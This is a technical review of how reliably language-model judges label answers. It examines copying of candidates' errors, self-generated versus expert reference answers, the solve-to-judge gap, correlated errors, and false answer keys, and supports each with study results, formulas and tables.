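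### How a judge copies a candidate's mistake

In one example from the same paper, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. The two candidate answers were $115 and $295. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 wrote down the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the question alone, it answered $280.

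Telling GPT-4 to solve the question independently first did not always prevent this. Another question asks how many integers satisfy $|x + 5| < 10$. The answer is 19, because the solution is $-15 < x < 5$ and the integers run from −14 to 4. One candidate stated 19 without showing any work, while the other derived the range correctly, step by step, but miscounted the integers as 20. GPT-4 got 19 when it solved the problem on its own, but as a judge its "independent" solution reproduced the second candidate's derivation, including the miscount, and it chose the wrong answer.

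A language model predicts each word from everything before it, so a worked solution in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce the same solution. Telling the judge to work independently leaves that text in the prompt. If the judge solves the problem in a separate call, without the candidates' answers, it can match a candidate's mistake only by making the same mistake itself. In the integer example, only the wrong candidate had written out any working, so the judge had none to copy from the correct one. The same would be true of the $f(2)$ pair, where one candidate answers only "0" and the other gives a full derivation of −8.

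*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also found that showing judges the reasoning behind an answer, rather than the answer alone, misled them. The effect was similar whether the judge was a separate model or the one that had written the answer.

Solving the problem separately can also save computation. Suppose a developer has six responses to one problem and compares all 15 pairs in both orders. Solve-first judging requires 30 solutions, one per call, while a self-generated reference requires only one. But an error in that solution can affect all 15 labels, whereas 30 fresh attempts would not all fail in the same way.

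### Self-generated references on a larger scale

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the same two arrangements on far more data. They tested eleven judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families on 21 sets of 100 questions, with each question answered by three weaker models. Judging was pointwise. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the judge saw one answer and stated whether its final result was correct. Their "CoT" baseline is solve-first judging because its prompt includes an instruction to solve the question before comparing answers. The self-reference prompt is nearly the same but adds the judge's own answer from an earlier, separate call.

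They first checked whether a judge that can answer a question also judges other answers to it correctly. The table shows how often four of the judges were right under the solve-first prompt on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. (Lin and colleagues describe these figures as accuracy in one place and as F1 scores in another, but they fit the rest of the data better as accuracy.)

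| Judge | Judge can answer, candidate right | Judge can answer, candidate wrong | Judge cannot answer, candidate right | Judge cannot answer, candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 60% | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 57% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 46% | 73% | 41% |

Llama 3.1 405B accepted 40% of the wrong answers to questions that it had answered correctly itself, although it was prompted to solve them again before judging. All eleven judges called too many answers correct, exceeding the true share on MMLU-Pro by 11 to 22 percentage points. The pattern was the same on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Judges that could solve the problem recognized nearly every right answer but rejected only 50–71% of the wrong ones. That range is imprecise because the GSM8K sample probably contained only 30 to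 40 wrong answers.

To measure the link between answering and judging on individual questions, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each question, let $G$ be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, $J$ be 1 if it judges the candidate correctly, and $A$ be 1 if the candidate is right. Then

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

is the correlation between answering and judging after removing the linear effect of the candidate's correctness on both. Without this correction, easy questions would inflate the link, because the candidate tends to be right on them and judges are good at approving right answers. With solve-first judging, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset and never reached 0.5. With self-generated references, it exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33, and the average rose by about 0.35.

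A stronger correlation doesn't by itself mean better judging. A judge that relies on its own answer will judge well when that answer is right and badly when it is wrong, and both raise the correlation. The correlation reached 0.93 for Llama 3.1 405B on MT-Bench writing tasks, but the "answer" there was a verdict on a pair of responses. The reference was the judge's own earlier verdict, so the figure mainly reflects how often the judge agreed with itself.

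On MMLU-Pro questions that the judges could answer, using their own answers as references raised their success at recognizing wrong answers from 46–75% to 78–97%. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its judgments got worse because it rejected correct answers that differed from its reference. The gains outweighed the losses for judges that answered more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between datasets.

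These results are much stronger evidence for a separate solution than the 20 MT-Bench judgments, but Lin and colleagues did not test preference pairs. Much of their gain comes from judges calling fewer answers correct. A judge that must choose between a right and a wrong answer can't approve both, so the gain may be smaller for pairs. On LLMBar, for example, self-generated references added at most 2.7 points over a verdict-only prompt, though few of those pairs have a single answer to compute.

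### Problems that judges can solve but misjudge

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured the same failure on preference pairs. Let $s = 1$ mean that the model solves a problem correctly when it simply answers it, and $j = 1$ that it picks the right response when it judges a pair of answers to that problem. They define the solve-to-judge gap as

$$P(j = 0 \mid s = 1),$$

the share of the solved problems on which the model judges wrongly. A model that made full use of its ability to solve would have a gap of zero. They tested twelve judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, drawn from MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The average gap over the three sets ranged from 13.9% to 37.3%. The table gives the MATH results for five judges.

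| Judge | Solves the problem | Judges the pair correctly | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 66.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.8% | 73.0% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.1% | 83.2% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.2% | 93.2% | 6.9% |
| RRM-32B (trained to judge) | 97.3% | 93.6% | 5.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 33.7% of the pairs whose problem it could solve and 33.2% of all pairs, so it misjudged about 32% of the pairs whose problem it could not solve. Being able to solve a problem made little difference to its judgment. The prompt that Sun and colleagues give for this model asks for a comparison and a short explanation, not a solution, so the model could easily judge without solving the problem. The two DeepSeek models, which are reasoning models, have much smaller gaps on MATH.

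In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$ and add its coordinates. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B got this answer when it solved the problem. When it judged responses to the problem, it praised one that had halved the $x$-coordinate instead of doubling it and reached 4. It then criticized the correct response on the grounds that (8, 2) did not follow from the transformation.

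When the prompt included the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH pairs rose from 66.8% to 94.1%, so comparing answers was not the main difficulty. Sun and colleagues conclude that models solve problems less well while judging than when they only have to answer.

The gap is harder to interpret on multiple-choice questions because a lucky guess counts as a solution. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.0% of the GPQA questions correctly, while guessing among four options gives 25%. If it could solve some questions and guessed the rest, it could solve only about 9%, and roughly 70% of its "solved" questions were lucky guesses. Its 44.5% gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of unused knowledge. The MATH figures are more reliable because free-form numerical answers are hard to guess.

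To close the gap, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before giving a verdict. Half the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. For tasks with no answer key, a separate reward model scored the solution. They also tried each half of the reward alone.

| Reward | Average solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy on PPE correctness pairs |
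|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Solution and verdict | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge, so the model also has to learn to use its result when it compares the candidates. With both rewards, it still misjudged 12.1% of the MATH pairs whose problems it could solve. It wrote its solution with both candidates in the prompt, so copying from them may explain some of these errors, but Sun and colleagues did not test solving the problem in a separate call.

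### The judge as a latent solver

The opposite problem is a judge that can't solve the task at all. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derive how well such a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones without a reference. They studied when an LLM judge could replace the answer key in systems that repeatedly revise an agent's written instructions and keep a revision only if it scores better.

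They treat the judge as a latent solver, which grades an answer by comparing it with its own solution, whether or not it writes that solution down. They make three assumptions. The judge's solution is right with probability $c$, its competence, regardless of which answer it is grading. When the solution is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the other $k - 1$ possible answers. The judge approves an answer exactly when it matches the solution.

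Under these assumptions, the judge approves a right answer with probability $c$. It approves a wrong answer only if its own solution is wrong in the same way, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. Chen and colleagues measure discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For a judge that only approves or rejects, this is

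$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

Chance level is 0.5. The judge exceeds it only if the bracket is positive, which requires $c > 1/k$, so the judge must solve the questions more often than a random guesser would. With free-text answers, $k$ is so large that two wrong answers almost never match by accident, and the formula approaches $(1+c)/2$.

Real errors aren't spread evenly, because models tend to fall for the same wrong options. If $\rho$ is the probability that the judge's solution matches a wrong answer it is grading, the formula becomes

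$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

Shared errors raise $\rho$ and lower the AUC, so the first formula gives an upper limit on the AUC. A judge with $c > 1/k$ can therefore still do no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues tested the limit with two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku. Each model answered the questions, which gives an estimate of $c$. Both then graded Haiku's answers, so Haiku was grading its own.

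| Task | Judge | Estimated $c$ | Highest AUC predicted | AUC observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

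For mathematics and factual questions, they compared each answer only with other answers to the same question. Otherwise a judge could score above chance by approving more answers to easy questions, which are more often right. On the factual questions, this restriction lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735. Preference pairs already meet this condition, since both responses answer the same prompt.

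Four of the five results fall within the limit, which is modest support for the theory because a noisy judge would also score below it. Haiku's result on GPQA exceeds the limit, and Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The GPQA figures mix different questions, which can inflate the AUC, and a judge may solve problems better when it can work from a candidate's reasoning. The second explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since help from the candidate could account for almost any excess. It also implies that seeing a candidate can help a judge as well as mislead it.

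The prediction that discrimination collapses when competence is low held up better. Sonnet solved 26.7% of the research mathematics questions, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC was slightly below chance. Four judges from other developers solved 8–21% of them and had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57. On GPQA, DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B solved 37% and 42%, well above the guessing rate of 25%, but their AUCs were only 0.48 and 0.47. In this model, a judge must beat the guessing rate to be useful, but beating it does not guarantee that the judge is useful.

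A developer applying this test shouldn't take $c$ from a published benchmark score. Sonnet scored 84.0% on the GPQA questions it finished, and 62.6% when unfinished questions counted as failures. It scored 54.7% on similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

The model applies only to questions with a single right answer, and only if the judge has no rubric or outside evidence. It also underestimates judges when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, one MT-Bench question asks for an $x$ with $4x^3 - 9x - 14 = 0$. A judge that can't solve a cubic equation can still substitute a candidate's answer, $x = 2$, and get 0. It may also spot a wrong unit or a false step, such as $2^3 = 6$, without solving the whole problem.

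### Why shared errors are worse than random ones

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for preference pairs. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a measurement. Suppose one candidate is right and the other wrong, and the judge picks whichever matches its own solution. It solves the problem correctly with probability $c$ and then always picks the right candidate. When its solution is wrong, it matches the wrong candidate with probability $m$, and the judge picks that one. Otherwise its solution matches neither candidate and it guesses. Its accuracy is

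$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{(1-c)(1-m)}{2}$$

If $c = 0.8$ and $m = 0.3$, the judge is right on 80% of pairs by solving the problem and on another 7% by guessing, for a total of 87%. If $c = 0.3$ and $m = 0.5$, it is right on 30% by solving and 17.5% by guessing. That total, 47.5%, is lower than the 50% expected from random labels.

| Judge solves correctly ($c$) | No shared errors ($m = 0$) | $m = 0.3$ | $m = 0.5$ | All errors shared ($m = 1$) |
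|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.0% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.0% |

In the $f(2)$ example, a judge that somehow gets 5 finds that neither 0 nor −8 agrees with it. It has to guess, and it is right half the time. A judge that miscalculates $2^3$ as 6 gets −8, like the polished response, and is wrong every time. So an unshared error costs half a label on average and a shared error costs a whole one. Accuracy falls below 50% when $(1-c)m > c$, which can only happen if the judge fails on more than half of the problems. (This is the latent-solver formula again, with $\rho = (1-c)m$.)

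Errors that the judge shares with a response are also harder to detect. Swapping the order of the candidates exposes a judge that chooses by position, but a judge that has wrongly calculated −8 picks the −8 response in both orders, so its wrong label looks reliable.

The formula also helps in choosing between the two methods. If the judge solves the problem with the candidates in the prompt, $m$ can rise because the judge may copy the wrong one, but $c$ can also rise if the right one helps it find the answer. If the judge solves the problem separately, $c$ stays at its unaided level and $m$ is limited to mistakes that both models would make anyway.

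Such mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is close to $m$. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Stronger judges should have a higher $c$, but their remaining errors are more likely to match those of a strong candidate. Choosing a judge from a different developer should lower $m$.

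Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. With that correlation, the ten provide about as much information as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

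### Cheaper judges and harder tasks

GPT-4 made its errors in addition and counting in 2023. By late 2026, the strongest models solve nearly all the problems in the older tests. In 2025, RRM-32B already solved 97.3% of the MATH problems that Sun and colleagues used. For a judge with $c$ near 1, the formula gives an accuracy near 100% for any $m$, provided that the judge solves the problem before it chooses.

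The limit now matters mainly for cheaper judges and harder tasks. A developer with hundreds of thousands of pairs to label may prefer a small model, and the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues tested had average gaps of 24–37% before their training. It is worth measuring how often such a judge's solutions are correct before using them as references, because they will mislead the judge if they are usually wrong.

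Some tasks remain hard even for a judge with the right answer, because a correct final number doesn't guarantee a correct derivation. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) altered a number partway through solutions to competition and exam problems. The judges still accepted 86–100% of the altered solutions, and the position of the error made almost no difference. They reacted only when the final answer was wrong. If both responses in a pair reach the right number but only one derivation is sound, comparing their results with the judge's own gives a tie, so the judge has to check the steps to label the pair correctly.

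## Reference answers supplied to the judge, correct and incorrect

A judge given a reference answer only has to compare each response with it, so it can label many pairs correctly even when it can't solve the problem, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Sun and colleagues' tests. The judge's competence then matters less, but its verdicts depend on whether the reference is right and on how the judge responds when the reference contradicts what the model learned in training.

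### Expert answers and the judge's own answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested supplied references on questions where experts had checked every response. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a worked answer, and Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators, who could see the worked answer, graded each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

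Five of the six models also served as judges. They could reason before each verdict and judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The prompt either contained no reference or gave the judge's own answer or the expert's answer as the reference. The annotators had also graded the judges' own answers, so the results can be split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between the judge and the experts on pairs.

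| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Expert answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

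Giving GPT-4o the expert answer raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had answered wrongly. If there were no ties, its accuracy would have risen from 65% to about 92%. Phi-4 did no better than chance on such questions until it had the expert answer. The gains were much smaller on questions the judges had answered correctly, where there was less room for improvement. The pattern was similar when the judges graded single responses instead of pairs, with GPT-4o's kappa rising from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it had answered wrongly.

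Giving each judge its own answer as a reference helped all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On the other questions it lowered kappa for four of the five, although most of those drops are within the margin of error. Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off when judges graded one answer at a time, and these results extend that finding to pairs.

GPT-4o's drop from 0.30 to 0.16 may overstate the harm that a wrong self-generated reference usually does. The judges had written some of the candidate responses, and Krumdick and colleagues appear to have reused those responses as the judges' own references, so the wrong response in some pairs would have been identical to the reference. Developers come close to this situation only when the same model writes and judges the responses.

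A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. With expert answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give better judgments than GPT-4o without them. However, the professionals needed about an hour to write and check each question and its worked answer.

### Correctness, authorship and self-preference

The expert answers might have helped because they were correct, or because of the style people had written them in. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues tested five kinds of reference with all five judges, on the questions for which annotators had found GPT-4o's answers correct. One kind was those GPT-4o answers. Wrong references were expert answers that people had edited to contain an error while keeping the style, and random references were answers to other questions.

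| Reference | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Expert answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o answer, verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Random answer from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong answer | 0.21 |

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. The table supports this, because the verified GPT-4o answers come close to the expert answers (the margins of error overlap), while the wrong answers, which people also wrote, do far worse than no reference. The 0.50 for random references calls for some caution because it is higher than the kappas for both groups of questions it combines (0.47 where the judge had answered correctly and 0.09 where it had not). It is also hard to see why an irrelevant answer would help, and the difference from no reference is well within the margin of error.

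Checking a model's answer may therefore be enough, and it should take less time than writing one. But GPT-4o answered 68% of the business questions correctly, so an expert would still have to write or repair the answers to the rest, which are the questions where judges most need a reference.

The choice of reference also affects self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own responses. When the judges graded single responses, they accepted incorrect answers more often if they had written them, whatever the reference. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and the expert answer reduced it. Krumdick and colleagues warn that even a verified reference may increase this bias if the judge wrote it. A reference in the judge's own words is likely to resemble its response, even in ways unrelated to correctness.

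### Errors in published answer keys

Developers often take references from an existing dataset and assume that they are right. One MT-Bench question asks for the area of the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The two sides that meet at the origin are perpendicular and have lengths $\sqrt{2}$ and $3\sqrt{2}$, so the area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}\cdot 3\sqrt{2} = 3.$$

MT-Bench's reference answer gave the triangle's area as 0, which would put all three vertices on one line. The usual coordinate formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|(-1)\cdot 3 - 3\cdot 1| = 3$, and a single sign error in it produces 0.

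GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for mathematics and reasoning were either incorrect or inconsistent (a correct final answer with invalid reasoning). MT-Bench supplies these references to the judge by default, so anyone who used it unmodified gave the judge these errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found similar errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the 99 physics questions they closely reviewed, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

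A wrong reference, like a judge's own wrong solution, does the most harm when a response contains the same error. If response A gives the triangle's area as 3 and response B makes the sign error and gets 0, a judge that follows MT-Bench's reference picks B. If B instead fails to halve the product and gets 6, the reference matches neither response. The hand-edited references in Krumdick and colleagues' test would rarely match a candidate's mistake, but a reference written by a language model may well match one.

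### Judges that mark correct physics answers down

Some judges follow a false reference even when the response is right. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school examinations and university textbooks. Each model marked every answer without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the false solutions by making one small change to the official ones, such as doubling the main number, flipping a sign, or changing a result by a factor of ten.

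The table gives the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available. Three people marked each answer, and the human mark is the one the majority gave. Their individual marks differed from the majority mark by 5.1% on average.

| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
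| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

All five models did much worse with a false solution than with none. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, they deducted about 29–60% of the marks on average, compared with roughly 4–12% under the other two conditions. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had found completely correct. But the models still awarded some marks for fully correct answers, so they did not always defer to the false solution. Some of these answers may have been explanations, in which one changed number or sign matters less.

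Yeadon and colleagues point out that false solutions did much less damage to the rank order of the marks. The correlation between the models' average marks and the human marks was 0.85 without a solution, 0.89 with the official one and 0.77 with a false one. Preference labels depend only on which response ranks higher, but these correlations don't show that a judge with a false solution would still choose the better of two answers to the same question. The test had only one response per question, so the correlations compare answers to different questions, and some of the agreement may reflect that some questions carry more marks or are easier than others.

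The official solutions mainly helped the models catch wrong answers. The number of questions on which all five models gave full marks to an answer that deserved none fell from 13 to two when the solutions were supplied. One of the 13 was about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the force from the water alone, about 4.2 million newtons, but the official answer of 28 million also includes atmospheric pressure. In this case, the solution clarifies the meaning of "total" as well as saving the judge some arithmetic.

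But with the official solutions, all five models gave zero to slightly more fully correct answers (12, up from 9). Comparing an answer with a reference still takes judgment. One question asks how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to 9.361, the same result with less rounding. Such a wrong label is less likely when the judge compares two responses, because the other response would have to look closer to the reference.

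Correct references are expensive, so a developer could first ask experts for references on the questions where models disagree most. When the five models marked without solutions, their marks differed most on the questions where their average was furthest from the human mark. The 20% of questions with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. This approach would miss the 13 wrong answers that all the models accepted.

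### Judges that reject answers matching the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* found what looks like the opposite problem. It replaced the reference answers to short factual questions from four datasets with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann (a plausible swap), or a person from an unrelated question, Joyce John II (a random swap). GPT-5 supplied the plausible alternatives. The judge then received single-sentence responses one at a time, each agreeing with either the original answer or the swapped one, and decided whether each was correct according to the reference in the prompt.

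The judge only had to check whether two names or terms matched, and with the original references it was nearly always right. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. It lists a separate accuracy with the original references for each type of swap because the test items differ.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Swapped reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Swapped reference |
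|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Accuracy fell most when both the reference and the response contained the swapped answer. The judge should have approved these responses because they matched the reference, but it often rejected them. The losses were smaller on PopQA, which has many "who" questions. A random swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 points on PopQA, compared with 49 on SciQ.

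Several further tests suggest that these judges failed because the reference contradicted their own knowledge rather than because they misinterpreted the task. When the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell more when the swapped answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and it fell less on questions whose answers change quickly, about which a model has less settled knowledge. Larger models within a family were no more reliable, and some were worse.

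### How both results can hold

When the reference is false, a response can either be true and contradict it or be false and match it. The table shows how three kinds of judge would treat each response.

| Response | Judge that follows the reference | Judge that follows its own knowledge | Judge that requires both to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, contradicts the reference | Rejects | Approves | Rejects |
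| False, matches the reference | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |

The physics marking study's main finding concerns true answers that contradict the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* averages over these and false answers that match the reference, and found the largest losses on the false answers. A judge that accepts an answer only when it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge would produce both findings. It would mark down correct physics answers that contradict the reference. With swapped references, it would reject every response and score 50%, because half of the responses match the reference and should be accepted. GPT-4o's 49.8% and Qwen-3-30B's 49.3% on SciQ are very close to that score.

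This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B scored only 36.2%. Even if it rejected every false answer that matched the reference, it must have approved at least 28% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. On those questions it ignored the reference, the opposite of what the physics markers did.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, seven judge models looked for errors in correct and incorrect written solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct. For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, the researchers replaced the true reference with the solution's own wrong answer. This lowered the share of solutions in which the judges reported an error by 66 percentage points compared with the true reference, and by 39 points compared with no reference. The false reference therefore suppressed objections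 that the judges would have raised without it. For 50 sound solutions, a false reference increased the share with a reported error by 58 points. In 83% of the newly reported cases, the judge placed the supposed error in an intermediate step. Both effects had the same direction in all seven models.

These judges followed the false reference in both situations, whereas GPT-4o and Llama on SciQ often did not, most likely because these judges were less sure of the answers. Few models can be confident about a question from Humanity's Last Exam, but most know basic scientific facts. The school and textbook physics questions probably fall in between, because a judge has to calculate most of the answers rather than recall them. This explanation fits the results of the tests with famous names and fast-changing facts, but no study has yet varied the judge's confidence while keeping the type of question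 fixed.

The type of false answer probably matters too. Doubling a number or flipping a sign gives a solution that looks reasonable, much like a plausible swap. GPT-4o lost 8–22 points on plausible swaps and 27–49 on random ones.

Newer models also follow references more closely. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and all the models in the physics marking study came out after GPT-5. Training a model to reason seems to have a similar effect. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points on SciQ under random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49. In the physics study, DeepSeek's reasoning model made slightly larger errors with false solutions (39.1%) than DeepSeek-V3.2 (36.9%).

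Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step gave less consistent results. It reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's error with false solutions from 36.9% to 25.3%, but it also reduced the error with official solutions and with no solution, so it may simply have made the marking more careful overall. For GPT-4o, it increased the loss from random swaps on SciQ from 49 to 66 points, perhaps because the reasoning reinforced the model's own answer, but reduced the loss on PopQA from 27 to 16 points.

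The instructions account for part of the difference. Yeadon and colleagues told their models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, but allowed them to credit a clearly correct alternative method. In *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-4o lost 49 points on SciQ from random swaps, but 34 with more forceful instructions. The length of the reference explains little, because many of the physics solutions were a single number, about as short as the names and terms in the factual datasets.

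### Whether the judge should be able to overrule the reference

The two studies also count opposite behaviours as errors. In the physics study, a judge should recognize a correct answer even if the solution in its prompt is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, the judge should apply the reference it receives, because facts change and a newer answer key may be more accurate than the model. Which standard is better depends on how often the reference and the judge are right.

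Suppose that the reference is right with probability $a$ and the judge's own answer with probability $c$, independently of each other. Among the questions on which exactly one of them is right, the reference is the right one in a share of

$$\frac{a(1-c)}{a(1-c) + c(1-a)}.$$

This exceeds one half whenever $a > c$. An answer key with the error rate found among the 99 physics questions has $a \approx 0.84$. With that key, the reference is right in 74% of these conflicts if the judge solves 65% of the questions, so the judge should usually follow it, but in only 22% if the judge solves 95%. An answer key that helps a weak judge can therefore mislead a stronger one. These figures are only a rough guide, because unclear questions are likely to cause errors in both the key and the judge.

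A prompt can forbid the judge to question the reference. This prevents the judge from rejecting an up-to-date answer because of old knowledge, or from replacing a correct solution with its own mistake, but it also prevents the judge from catching errors in the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges sometimes recognized a wrong reference and graded the response correctly anyway. However, most of the approvals that contradicted a wrong reference were mistakes, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they did not. Letting the judge overrule the reference is therefore useful mainly when the judge can solve the questions reliably.

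One way to avoid the choice is to have the model answer each question separately, then have a person review any answers that conflict with the answer key. This finds errors in the key before they affect any labels, except where the model gives the same wrong answer.

### Right answers reached by false steps

Even a correct reference gives the judge limited help if it contains only the final answer. Suppose a response to the triangle question gives the lengths of the two sides from the origin as 2 and 3, and therefore the area as $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot 3 = 3$. Both lengths are wrong, but the result matches the reference.

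Solutions with a right answer but a false step are not rare on hard questions. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 questions, and none of the errors were planted. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two language models labelled all of them in a debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing the source of each label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step, so about one in six of the right answers had a flawed derivation.

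Eight judges then looked for errors with and without the true answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it (chance is 0.5). The gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among solutions with a right answer but a false step, where judges had to check the reasoning to find the error, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The prompt included a warning that a correct final answer does not make the reasoning sound.

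The result for the 24 solutions is less certain than the rest. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels, and when the physicists and the language models both located an error in a solution, they named the same step only 51% of the time. The interval still rules out a gain of more than about 3 points, far below the 30 points for wrong answers. The result is also consistent with the earlier finding that judges accept solutions with an altered step as long as the final answer is right.

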